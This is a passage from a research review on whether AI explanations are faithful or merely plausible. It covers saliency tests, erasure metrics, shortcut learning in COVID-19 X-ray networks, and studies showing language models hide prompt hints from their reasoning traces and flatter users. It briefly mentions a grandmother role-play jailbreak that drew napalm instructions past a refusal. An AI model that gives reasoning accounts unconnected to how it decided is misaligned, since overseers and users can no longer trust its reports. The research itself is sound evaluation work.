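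These tests can rule out a method but cannot show that it is faithful, because a map could respond to every change in the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. The choice of images also affects which methods fail. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks in which each image contained several objects but only one determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did, and its maps highlighted the relevant object. The paper still accepts that a method cannot explain a model if its output does not depend on that model.

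### Asking people to predict the model

In forward simulation, people see an input and its explanation, but not the model, and predict the model's output. Researchers compare their accuracy with that of people who saw only the input. The test appears to comply with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against having people rate explanations, since participants only predict outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg treat it as an extension of surrogate fidelity, with a person turning the explanation into a prediction.

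A plausible but unfaithful explanation can still lead readers to predict the model's output correctly. For example, a clinician who sees the pneumonia note with explanation A will probably predict a high output, which is correct. Asking readers to predict the output for an altered note is a better test. If researchers delete "portable", a reader of explanation A would expect little change, while a reader of explanation B would expect a large drop. The output falls from 0.90 to 0.40, which matches the prediction from explanation B.

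Recruiting people for every comparison is slow, so some researchers train a second model to take their place. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) describes a version in which the second model learns from inputs paired with the dataset's reference explanations. Researchers then check whether the tested model's explanations make the second model's predictions more accurate. People typically write the reference explanations, so human expectations influence this test too.

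### Planting a shortcut

For most models nobody knows the correct explanation, but researchers can build a case in which they know at least part of it. For example, they could add a meaningless code such as "Q7" to every training note from a patient with pneumonia and train a new classifier. The classifier might still learn from the other words instead, so they would insert and delete the code in new notes to check that the classifier responds to it. They would then count how often each explanation method ranks "Q7" as the most important word.

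Haufe and colleagues list several datasets of this kind. One adds artificial lesions to real brain scans, and another marks the class by changing the colour of particular parts of an object. Tests can also look for false alarms. Ambsdorf describes a framework, developed by Camburu and colleagues, that uses models with a built-in selector. It identifies words that are irrelevant to the prediction and checks that an attribution method gives them low scores. The framework works only for models built this way, and it does not check whether the method ranks the relevant words correctly.

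An explanation method that misses a planted code has clearly failed. Finding the code is weaker evidence that the method works, because real shortcuts are often more diffuse, like the traces in an X-ray that let Zech and colleagues' networks recognise where it was taken. Haufe and colleagues regard such benchmarks as a partial check that researchers should combine with theoretical analysis.

### Inputs the model has never seen

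Radiology departments would not normally receive a note that says only "fever, crackles". If the classifier has never seen a two-word note, its output of 0.35 may partly reflect how unusual the input is. Erasing a square from an X-ray creates the same problem. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) criticises common tests for never checking whether altered inputs resemble the training data, and for treating the test itself as the truth about the model.

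*ICE* (2026) compared two ways of removing words from an input, deleting them and replacing them with retrieved text. Replacement keeps the input looking natural but may introduce other words that affect the prediction. The choice of method changed estimates of faithfulness by up to 44 percentage points.

It proposes comparing each explanation with random selections of the same number of words, repeating the comparison for each way of removing words, and reporting how often the explanation does better, with a confidence interval. If the removal methods agree, the evidence is strong. If they disagree, the gap between them indicates how uncertain the result is. DeYoung and colleagues had already reported average scores for random rankings, but without a statistical test for individual explanations. Explanation A would do poorly on this test. Four of the ten possible pairs of the note's five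 words include "portable", and deleting any of those four pairs would probably lower the output much more than deleting "fever" and "crackles" does.

Other remedies change the model or what replaces the removed parts of the input. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises several of them. ROAR ("remove and retrain") retrains the network on inputs with the highlighted parts removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. But the retrained network is not the one the explanation was about. ROAD fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining. Its developers also found that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class, so a network might recognise a heart from a heart-shaped hole.

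A more demanding solution is to train the model on the kind of altered input used in the test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if the model has had this training, which rules out most existing models.

### Redundant evidence and conflicting scores

Erasure can also miss evidence that the model uses. Suppose another invented classifier ignores "portable" and treats "fever" and "crackles" as interchangeable, so either word alone has almost the same effect as both. "Cough" adds evidence that neither can replace. The output for the full note is again 0.90.

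| Highlighted words | Output without them | Comprehensiveness | Output with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fever" | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| "cough" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| "fever, crackles" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Comprehensiveness tests an explanation by deleting the words it cites and measuring how much the model's output changes. Suppose a classifier reads a clinical note containing "fever" and "crackles", and either word is enough to support its prediction. Deleting only "fever" hardly changes the output, so the test makes "fever" look irrelevant even though the classifier uses it. Deleting both words shows that they matter, but a tester has to know which words to delete together. A note of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as notes get longer.

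The two measures also rank "fever" and "cough" differently, with "cough" better on comprehensiveness and "fever" better on sufficiency. The classifier relies on "fever" even though the word is sufficient but not necessary for its prediction. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, interprets this pattern as a sign of a neat justification that does not reflect what the model relied on. That may be right in some cases, but the scores alone cannot distinguish redundant evidence from evidence the model never used.

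Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of three tests (comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity) can rank explanations in opposite orders. They then wrote eight common tests in a single mathematical form with three choices: which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. Some tests check whether the output depends on the highlighted features, some check whether those features are enough to support it, and others check whether the explanation's scores predict how much the output changes when the input is altered.

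In their view, the tests disagree because an explanation can be interpreted in more than one way. Highlighting "cough" could mean that the output depends on the word or that the word is enough to produce it, and only the first is true for this classifier. More precise measurement would not resolve this, so they want researchers to choose a test that suits the explanation's purpose and to justify the choice. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether a prediction would change without the word "portable" needs a test of comprehensiveness. The justification matters because, as Haufe and colleagues note, developers can make their own method look especially faithful by picking a favourable metric.

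Haufe and colleagues also object that erasure tests share the flaws of the methods they are supposed to check. Their main example is the suppressor variable, a feature that improves predictions but carries no information about the answer by itself. Suppose blood pressure rises with both age and a disease, and the disease is unrelated to age. A model can predict the disease better by correcting blood pressure for age. Removing age then makes the predictions worse, so an explanation that ranks age as important passes the erasure test.

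Whether this is a failure depends on what the explanation is meant to show. The model does use age, so an explanation that names age describes its process accurately, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that age is a sign of the disease. Similarly, a model could remove the effect of sex from its other inputs by putting weight on a job applicant's sex. A high score for sex would then not show that the model favoured men or women. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret such scores correctly without knowing how the features in the training data are related.

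### What common attribution scores cannot reveal

Even an attribution computed without error may not answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over a set of reference inputs. Linearity means that, if the features do not interact in the model, each one gets the score it would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used Shapley method, have both properties.

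Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk from body temperature alone, and both this patient's estimated risk and the average for the reference patients are 0.6. Completeness requires the score for temperature to equal the difference between the two, which is 0, even if a half-degree rise in temperature would raise the estimated risk to 0.9. The score depends on the model's estimates for the reference patients, who may be nothing like this one.

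Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this. For any score and any behaviour close to the input, there is a model that has both. A user who sees only the score therefore cannot tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. They framed the user's task as a statistical test and measured its sensitivity, the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and its specificity, the chance of not reporting it when it is absent. For complete and linear methods,

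specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing.

The theorem guarantees failure only in the worst case, and real training might rarely produce the models that cause it. The theorem requires a model class flexible enough to contain such models. Neural networks usually meet this condition, but the theorem does not apply to linear models. It also concerns features that can take a range of values, so it does not directly cover a word that is either present or absent.

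Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used attribution scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image experiments tested scores for single pixels, which is a harsh standard for methods that people normally use to find regions.

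The practical risk is that people read a score of zero as "no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. They propose defining the question and querying the model directly instead. To learn whether a model responds to ten pixels of a watermark, a tester changes those pixels many times and records the output. In their worked example, a tester using about 20,000 queries detects a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

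### Grading faithfulness by degree

Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that researchers mostly used such tests to show that a method was unfaithful, by finding a case where it failed. They consider this unproductive because they expect every method to fail somewhere. They would rather know when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice.

Explanation methods should be graded separately for each task, because in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, plain gradients were informative for some tabular data but not for images. A grade for each input would suit a doctor, who needs to know whether the explanation for a particular patient is reliable and has little use for a grade of the method as a whole.

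*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires an attribution to predict, within a stated tolerance, how much specified changes will affect the output. Suppose a method gives "portable" a score of 0.45 in the pneumonia note, and deleting the word lowers the output by 0.50. The error is 0.05, which is within a tolerance of 0.10. If a method gives "fever" and "crackles" 0.20 each, it predicts that deleting both will lower the output by 0.40. The actual drop is 0.04, so the error is 0.36 and the method fails. Researchers have also started to grade written explanations. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) replaces yes-or-no tests of reasoning traces with a measure of how much the prediction changes.

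Grading faithfulness still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the tolerance. An error of 0.10 may not matter at an output of 0.90 but could reverse a decision at 0.52. The grade also holds only for the changes the researchers tested. Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact criteria for the field to work out, and Shanklin and colleagues' results suggest that no single scale will suit every use.

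## When the two standards conflict

The clinician's markings and the erasure tests rank the two explanations of the invented pneumonia note in opposite orders because the classifier relies on a word that the clinician would ignore. Conflicts like this arise when a model learns to use evidence that experts reject, so a faithful explanation looks wrong to them. They also arise when developers choose or train an explanation method to match what experts expect, regardless of how the model made its decision.

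### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built networks in the same way and audited them in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their training data combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of patients without the disease from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis.

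The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Valencian X-rays, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region, also did much worse on outside data. The drop remained with simpler networks, and when an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

Heat maps suggested a cause: they sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted arrows, the edges of the film and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the two collections. The maps also highlighted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19.

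A strange heat map can also come from a faulty explanation method, so DeGrave and colleagues altered the films and ran the networks again. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative film. A marker typical of positive films raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative films lowered them. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the film also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

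Testing at a new hospital does not always expose a shortcut. In both collections, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and positioning differed between positive and negative films. Some of the performance that remained after the move to Valencia may therefore have come from these clues. Since the networks lost half of their original performance there, DeGrave and colleagues concluded that signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the original total.

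Better data can remove particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check a dataset for one kind of shortcut. Sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative films in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three came from the Valencian project that had supplied DeGrave and colleagues with COVID-19 films, so a dataset can pass these two checks and still contain other shortcuts. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, the problem also extends beyond COVID-19 and particular network designs, and more data does not necessarily help.

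### Explanations made to look right

Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented film review to show how training an explanation on human rationales can hide a shortcut. The reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. A selector, trained to choose the words people would highlight, passes some words to a predictor, which wrongly classifies the review as negative. Suppose "Iran" predicts negative reviews better than "disappointed" does, because people also write "not disappointed". Few people would give "Iran" as their reason, so training rewards a selector that reaches its verdict from "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the verdict, but someone reading the explanation would think the system had merely misunderstood "disappointed".

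Developers can get a similar result without training anything. If they try sixteen heat-map methods on one network and keep the method whose maps radiologists like best, they have optimised the explanation for plausibility without changing the network. Jin, Li and Hamarneh make this point in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (XAI means explainable AI). Agarwal and colleagues point out that language models come under similar pressure when their training rewards answers that people find coherent.

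Shortening an explanation also makes it somewhat less faithful. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that an explanation with no error must be as complex as the model, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) shows that in a sufficiently complex environment, a model cannot perform well and also have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. These results concern brevity, and a short explanation need not be convincing. They also rule out only complete faithfulness. For example, the word "portable" leaves out most of what the pneumonia classifier computes, but it still gives a doctor the most important information about the prediction.

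### A lower bound on the conflict

If reasons are simply sets of words, a short calculation shows how much the two standards must conflict for a given model. It is only an illustration. Let M be the words the model relies on, E the words the expert would cite and R the words in the explanation. The Jaccard distance between two sets is one minus their intersection over union:

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

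Identical sets have a distance of 0, and sets with no words in common have a distance of 1. In this picture, an explanation is more faithful the smaller d(R, M) is, and more plausible the smaller d(R, E) is. Jaccard distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third set is never shorter than the direct route:

d(R, M) + d(R, E) ≥ d(M, E)

To see why, suppose we shuffle all the words in the note and find the word from each set that comes first. Two sets A and B have the same first word exactly when the earliest word in their union belongs to both, which has probability |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Their Jaccard distance is therefore the probability that their first words differ. Whenever the first words of M and E differ, the first word of R must differ from at least one of them, so the distance between M and E cannot exceed the sum of their distances from R.

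For the classifier that relies mainly on "portable", M contains only that word and E contains "cough", "fever" and "crackles". The sets share no words, so the bound is 1.

| Explanation | Distance from the model's reasons | Distance from the clinician's reasons | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "fever, crackles" | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| B: "portable" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "cough, fever, crackles" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
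| "portable, cough, fever, crackles" | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The compromise in the last row does no better in total than explanation B, because it gains exactly as much agreement with the clinician as it loses with the model.

For the classifier that relies on "fever" and "crackles", M and E share two of three words, so the bound is 1/3. Explanation A reaches it, with a distance of 0 from the model's reasons and 1/3 from the clinician's. A better explanation method can bring the sum of the two distances down to the bound but no further. Lowering the bound itself requires changing the model, for instance by training it to use the evidence experts use, or changing the expert's mind.

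Sets of words treat reliance as all or nothing, although deleting "fever" and "crackles" lowered the first classifier's output slightly, by 0.04. They also don't record whether a word counted for or against the prediction, and they can't distinguish two ways of using the same evidence. A network that exploits contrast, as in COVIDx, might produce a heat map over the lungs that matches a radiologist's outline, even though the radiologist was looking for disease there. There is also no single correct set for either the model or the expert, because different faithfulness tests give different results about what a model relies on, and experts disagree about what matters.

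The picture also leaves out explanations that are plausible without agreeing with the expert's own evidence. Jin and colleagues use the example of telling bees from flies to show that adding a written description to a highlighted region can make an explanation easier to understand, even if the region is no closer to the one people would choose. Likewise, a clinician might reject the bare word "portable" but believe a sentence saying that the classifier uses it because staff X-ray the sickest patients at the bedside. The clinician would still consider the word a bad reason for a diagnosis but would find the sentence a convincing account of the classifier.

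### Tests that measured both standards

The bound allows explanations to do well on both standards when models and experts rely on similar evidence. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, looked for such cases in three text tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising what a user wants from a voice assistant, and sorting newsgroup posts by topic. They applied six attribution methods to two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. To test faithfulness, they replaced important words and measured the effect on the output. To test plausibility, they compared each method's ranking of the words with one by GPT-4, which stood in for a human expert.

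Shapley values and LIME generally did best on both standards. On the newsgroup posts, with BERT, Shapley values had a comprehensiveness of 0.89 and LIME 0.69, while the gradient and attention methods scored between 0.13 and 0.44. The words GPT-4 chose as important scored 0.58, although GPT-4 had no access to BERT's workings. Those words often influenced BERT's predictions too. Lu and Ma concluded that developers could aim for both standards at once.

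The evidence on plausibility is weaker than the evidence on faithfulness. The only human check on GPT-4 was a single NLP researcher, whose rankings correlated with GPT-4's at 0.71 to 0.86 on the first two tasks. Over all the words in a text, the methods' rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. Shapley values and LIME shared more than 60% of their top four words with GPT-4 on those two tasks, but the texts averaged only seven to nine words, so two random choices of four words would share roughly half. The models were also right more than 90% of the time on both tasks, so their predictions may have seldom depended on reasons that people would find odd. Models known to rely on shortcuts would provide a harder test.

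*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (2026) compared five variants of heat-map methods on three networks that detect cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. Pathologists had annotated 2,847 of the patches. On the network with the best overlap scores, GradCAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, had the highest mean intersection over union (IoU) with their annotations, at 0.52. SHAP had 0.46 and the original Grad-CAM 0.38.

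SHAP ranked first on faithfulness, scoring 0.61 on a test that tracks how the output changes as researchers alter the most important regions first. The study's results do not show that developers "cannot have both in a single tool", as Yesil Science's news summary of the study, *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026), concludes from the two rankings. SHAP's disadvantage in overlap was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so it may have been about as plausible as the leading method. The study also used a single benchmark and did not test how pathologists work with the maps.

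Overlap with the pathologists was higher for more accurate networks, with a correlation of 0.81 across fifteen combinations of method and network. One would expect this if more accurate networks rely more on the tumour itself, which would lower the bound. But the fifteen combinations involve only three networks, too few to establish a general rule.

*Automated leukemia detection from microscopic images using deep transfer learning* (2026) also found no visible conflict between the two standards. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the relevant part of the cell in 89.5% to 91.6% of images. In a test of the maps' faithfulness, the networks' confidence fell by only 12% to 14% on average. The same network scored best on both standards. However, these figures cover only Grad-CAM, so they do not show whether a more plausible method would have been less faithful.

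None of these studies shows whether the standards conflict often or rarely. Explanations can score well on both standards on average even if the two conflict seriously on the inputs where a model uses a shortcut, which are the inputs a doctor most needs to know about.

### The case against pursuing plausibility

If the standards conflict, developers have to decide which to prioritize. Jacovi and Goldberg base their answer on the purposes of explanation. Drawing on research into how people explain things to each other, they list learning from the explainer, checking or correcting the explainer's understanding, assigning blame, and persuading. Persuasion serves the explainer, while the other purposes can serve the person who asked. This mismatch is the basis of their ethical objection to pursuing plausibility.

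Jin and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. People normally assume that an explanation reflects how the explainer decided, and that good reasons go with good decisions. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for an AI system. A method that scores well on plausibility makes the reasons look good whether the prediction is right or wrong. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a misleading explanation.

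An explanation that is misleading in this sense can still be faithful. If the classifier that relies on "fever" and "crackles" outputs 0.90 for a patient who has heart failure, explanation A describes the classifier correctly but convinces the doctor of a wrong diagnosis. Making explanations more faithful would therefore not remove all the misleading ones, and Jin and colleagues accept that developers may have to control those separately.

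In one worked example, a model is right 90% of the time. A hospital chooses the most plausible of several explanation methods, and doctors accept 5 percentage points more of the model's predictions than they would have with the second most plausible. If an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct, 10% of the extra predictions they accept are wrong, so doctors accept wrong predictions in another 0.5% of cases.

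The example leaves out the other 4.5%, in which doctors accept correct predictions that they would otherwise have rejected. Whether patients are better off depends on how often the doctors' own judgement would have been right in those cases. If that is less than 90% of the time, the more plausible method improves accuracy overall. Jin and colleagues reject this kind of trade-off. They regard honesty and users' autonomy as necessary for better performance, and they compare explanations to peer reviewers and opposition parties, whose job is to find fault.

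Another test of the idea used a brain tumour task, with sixteen heat-map methods and five networks that were right about 89% of the time. Methods whose maps were more plausible on average also produced misleading explanations more often. This is partly true by definition, because an explanation had to be highly plausible to count as misleading. The methods also differed in faithfulness, and the sample was too small to separate the effect of faithfulness from that of plausibility.

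### Conditions for a team to beat its members

Jin and colleagues use two theorems to answer the argument that plausible explanations are valuable because they help doctors and models work together. Let h be the accuracy of the doctor alone, m the accuracy of the model alone and t the accuracy of the two as a team. The doctor sees a prediction with its explanation, then either accepts the prediction or relies on their own judgement. The more plausible the explanation, the more likely the doctor is to accept the prediction.

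Theorem 1 says that if plausibility is independent of whether the prediction is correct, the team cannot beat its better member:

t ≤ max(h, m)

The reason is easiest to see if the doctor accepts a fixed share a of predictions, regardless of whether the doctor or the model is right. The team's accuracy is then an average of the two:

t = a·m + (1 − a)·h

With h = 0.80, m = 0.90 and a = 0.5, the team is right 85% of the time. More plausible explanations raise a and bring the team's accuracy closer to 90%, but never above it. At 90%, the hospital could have used the model alone. The result also requires acceptance to be unrelated to the doctors' own errors. The average would not hold if doctors tended to accept predictions in the cases they would have got wrong themselves.

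Theorem 2 gives the conditions for doing better. Let Fr be the share of the model's right predictions that the doctor accepts, and Fw the share of its wrong ones. If the doctor's errors are independent of the model's, the team's accuracy is

t = h + m(1 − h)·Fr − h(1 − m)·Fw

The middle term is the gain from accepting right predictions in cases the doctor would have got wrong. The last term is the loss from accepting wrong predictions in cases the doctor would have got right. Requiring t to exceed both h and m gives the theorem's conditions, with k = h(1 − m) / (m(1 − h)):

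- if h ≥ m, the team beats both members when Fr > k·Fw
- if m > h, it does so when Fr > k·Fw + (m − h) / (m(1 − h))

For h = 0.80 and m = 0.90, k is about 0.44 and the extra term is about 0.56. A doctor who accepts 95% of right predictions and 60% of wrong ones meets the condition, since 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.82, and the team is right 92.3% of the time. If a more persuasive method leads the doctor to accept 98% of both right and wrong predictions, the team's accuracy falls to 89.8%, slightly below the model's own 90%.

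Explanations therefore help the team most if they look less plausible when the prediction is wrong. Jin and colleagues accept the use of plausibility for this purpose. Developers could measure whether explanations are more plausible for right predictions than for wrong ones, instead of trying to raise plausibility everywhere. This may be difficult, because Chapagai and colleagues' rough measure of plausibility hardly differed between right and wrong alarms at the hospital that supplied the training data.

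Neither theorem requires the explanation to be faithful. Any signal that tracks correctness can satisfy the conditions, including a confidence score. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations with confidence scores on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. People working with the AI did better than either alone on every task, but explanations brought no apparent benefit over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations also made people rely more on the AI's recommendations when those were wrong, which corresponds to a higher Fw.

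The formula also assumes that the doctor's errors are independent of the model's. A doctor who misreads the same films as the model gains little by rejecting its wrong predictions. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives the example of two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. If they trained at the same institution and their errors have a correlation of 0.80, combining their judgements probably cannot improve on either of them, but it can if the correlation is 0.40. The exact threshold holds only in a simplified case, but the example suggests that a model trained on a hospital's own diagnoses may do little to improve those of its doctors, however good the model's explanations are.

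### Different priorities for different uses

Agarwal and colleagues weigh plausibility against faithfulness differently depending on how a language model is used. They put healthcare, finance and law at one end of a range and say that faithfulness there "cannot be compromised" because a decision based on false reasons can cause serious harm. They put education, storytelling and other creative uses at the other end, where an explanation has to engage people and make sense to them. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* gives plausibility more weight in medicine than they do, and presents a balance between the two standards as a way to build trust.

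The ranking is a judgement about consequences, and Agarwal and colleagues offer no measurements to support it. One of their own examples also fits it badly. A chatbot refused to explain how to make napalm, citing the words "produce" and "napalm" in the request. When the user asked it to play a grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory, it gave instructions, although the request still contained "napalm". They favour plausibility in conversation, but anyone who took the chatbot's first explanation as an account of its safeguards would have overestimated them.

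Which standard should take priority may depend more on the reader's question than on the field. In medicine, for example, two people using the same system may need different explanations. A medical student who asks why crackles suggest pneumonia needs a clear and medically correct answer, which need not describe the model. A doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction for a patient needs to know what the model relied on.

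### Implausible explanations as warnings

Putting faithfulness first can leave a doctor with an explanation that makes no medical sense. Agarwal and colleagues reply that such explanations are useful because, like explanation B, they let clinicians check whether the model used reasonable features. On this view, experts still use their sense of what is plausible, but they use it to judge the model's reasons. If developers have already selected explanations for plausibility, experts can't use those explanations to detect when the model relies on unreasonable features.

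In the audit by DeGrave and colleagues, the heat maps raised suspicion only because someone knew that side markers and the edges of a film don't indicate whether a patient has COVID-19. If the researchers had chosen a method because its maps stayed inside the lungs, they might have missed the markers.

An implausible explanation is only a reason to investigate. The explanation method may be at fault, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers and measured the effect. The model may also have found a real sign of disease unknown to doctors. A swap test cannot settle that question, because a network would respond to a genuine new sign too. Testing the model on films from other hospitals helps, since most shortcuts should fail there and a genuine sign should not, but some shortcuts, such as a patient's sex or position, can predict the diagnosis at several hospitals. Deciding whether an unfamiliar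 reason is a shortcut or a discovery therefore takes medical knowledge as well as tests of the model.

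## Written explanations from language models

If a model's explanation is implausible, a doctor may notice that the model relies on a shortcut. A language model that explains its own answers is less likely to reveal a shortcut this way, because its training favours explanations that people find convincing.

### Why self-explanations sound right

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. It learns from textbooks and case reports, for example, what a good reason for a diagnosis looks like. People then compare or rate its answers, and developers train it to give the kind of answer people prefer. Agarwal and colleagues say both stages make the model's explanations plausible. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), so readers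 may get explanations that match what they already believe.

Neither stage of training compares the explanation with the computation that produced the answer. The first rewards the model for matching human text, and in the second, raters see only what the model wrote. The sentence "The crackles suggest pneumonia" gets the same rating whether the crackles, the word "portable" or a remark by the user determined the answer. This training doesn't require faithful explanations, though a model may still learn to give them because true reasons are often convincing.

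Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that a model can examine how it reached a decision. The model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, and has no separate record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of self-explanations depended heavily on the model and the task, and concluded that people could not generally trust them.

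### Hints and damaged reasoning

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its own answer by adding something to the prompt that they expect to influence the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in example questions so that the correct answer always came first. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified their choice without mentioning the pattern.

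Agarwal and colleagues describe a model that was asked whether "David Silva took a throw in" was a plausible sentence about football. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throws. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own.

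In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning trace instead of the question, to test whether the answer depended on the trace or the model had settled on the answer beforehand.

| Edit to the trace | What should happen if the answer depends on the trace's content |
|---|---|
| Cut it off before the end | The answer changes |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The answer changes |
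| Replace it with meaningless symbols, such as dots | The answer changes |
| Reword the beginning and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |

The rewording test checks a model's written explanation for hidden information. If a paraphrase with the same meaning changes the model's answer, the original wording may have carried information that a reader cannot see.

Lanham and colleagues found that models relied heavily on their reasoning traces in some tasks and mostly ignored them in others. Larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. Traces improved the models' answers, but the improvement did not seem to come from the extra computation alone or from particular wording.

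In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models trained to write long traces before answering disclose the hints they are given. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the test used six kinds of hint on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports that the models disclosed the hints at low rates. *Lie to Me* also describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models not trained to write long traces. That study used only hints that appealed to sycophancy, so it is weak evidence about other kinds.

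*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also give unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without planted hints. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", and argue differently each time. The paper reported that reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

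### Results on recent models

Hint tests work only when the model is swayed by the hint, and newer models are swayed less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this a vanishing signal in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, in which the company admitted that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

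Their alternative is a version of forward simulation in which five other language models replace the human readers. One of the tested models answers a question, such as whether a patient described in a few lines has heart disease, and explains its answer. A predictor model then guesses what the tested model will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

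gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

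Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

A large gain does not prove that an explanation came from knowledge of the model's own process. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families lost even less. Another model's explanation gave about nine-tenths of the benefit, perhaps because the models tend to reason alike. The small extra gain from a model's own explanations appeared in all five families, which suggests that models have some knowledge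 of themselves that other models lack.

For the newest models, most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from the developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by October 2026. Anthropic's tests consistently found some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces were less faithful than those of an earlier model in some situations. Google DeepMind did not systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports. The companies test faithfulness differently, so their results do not show whose model is the most faithful.

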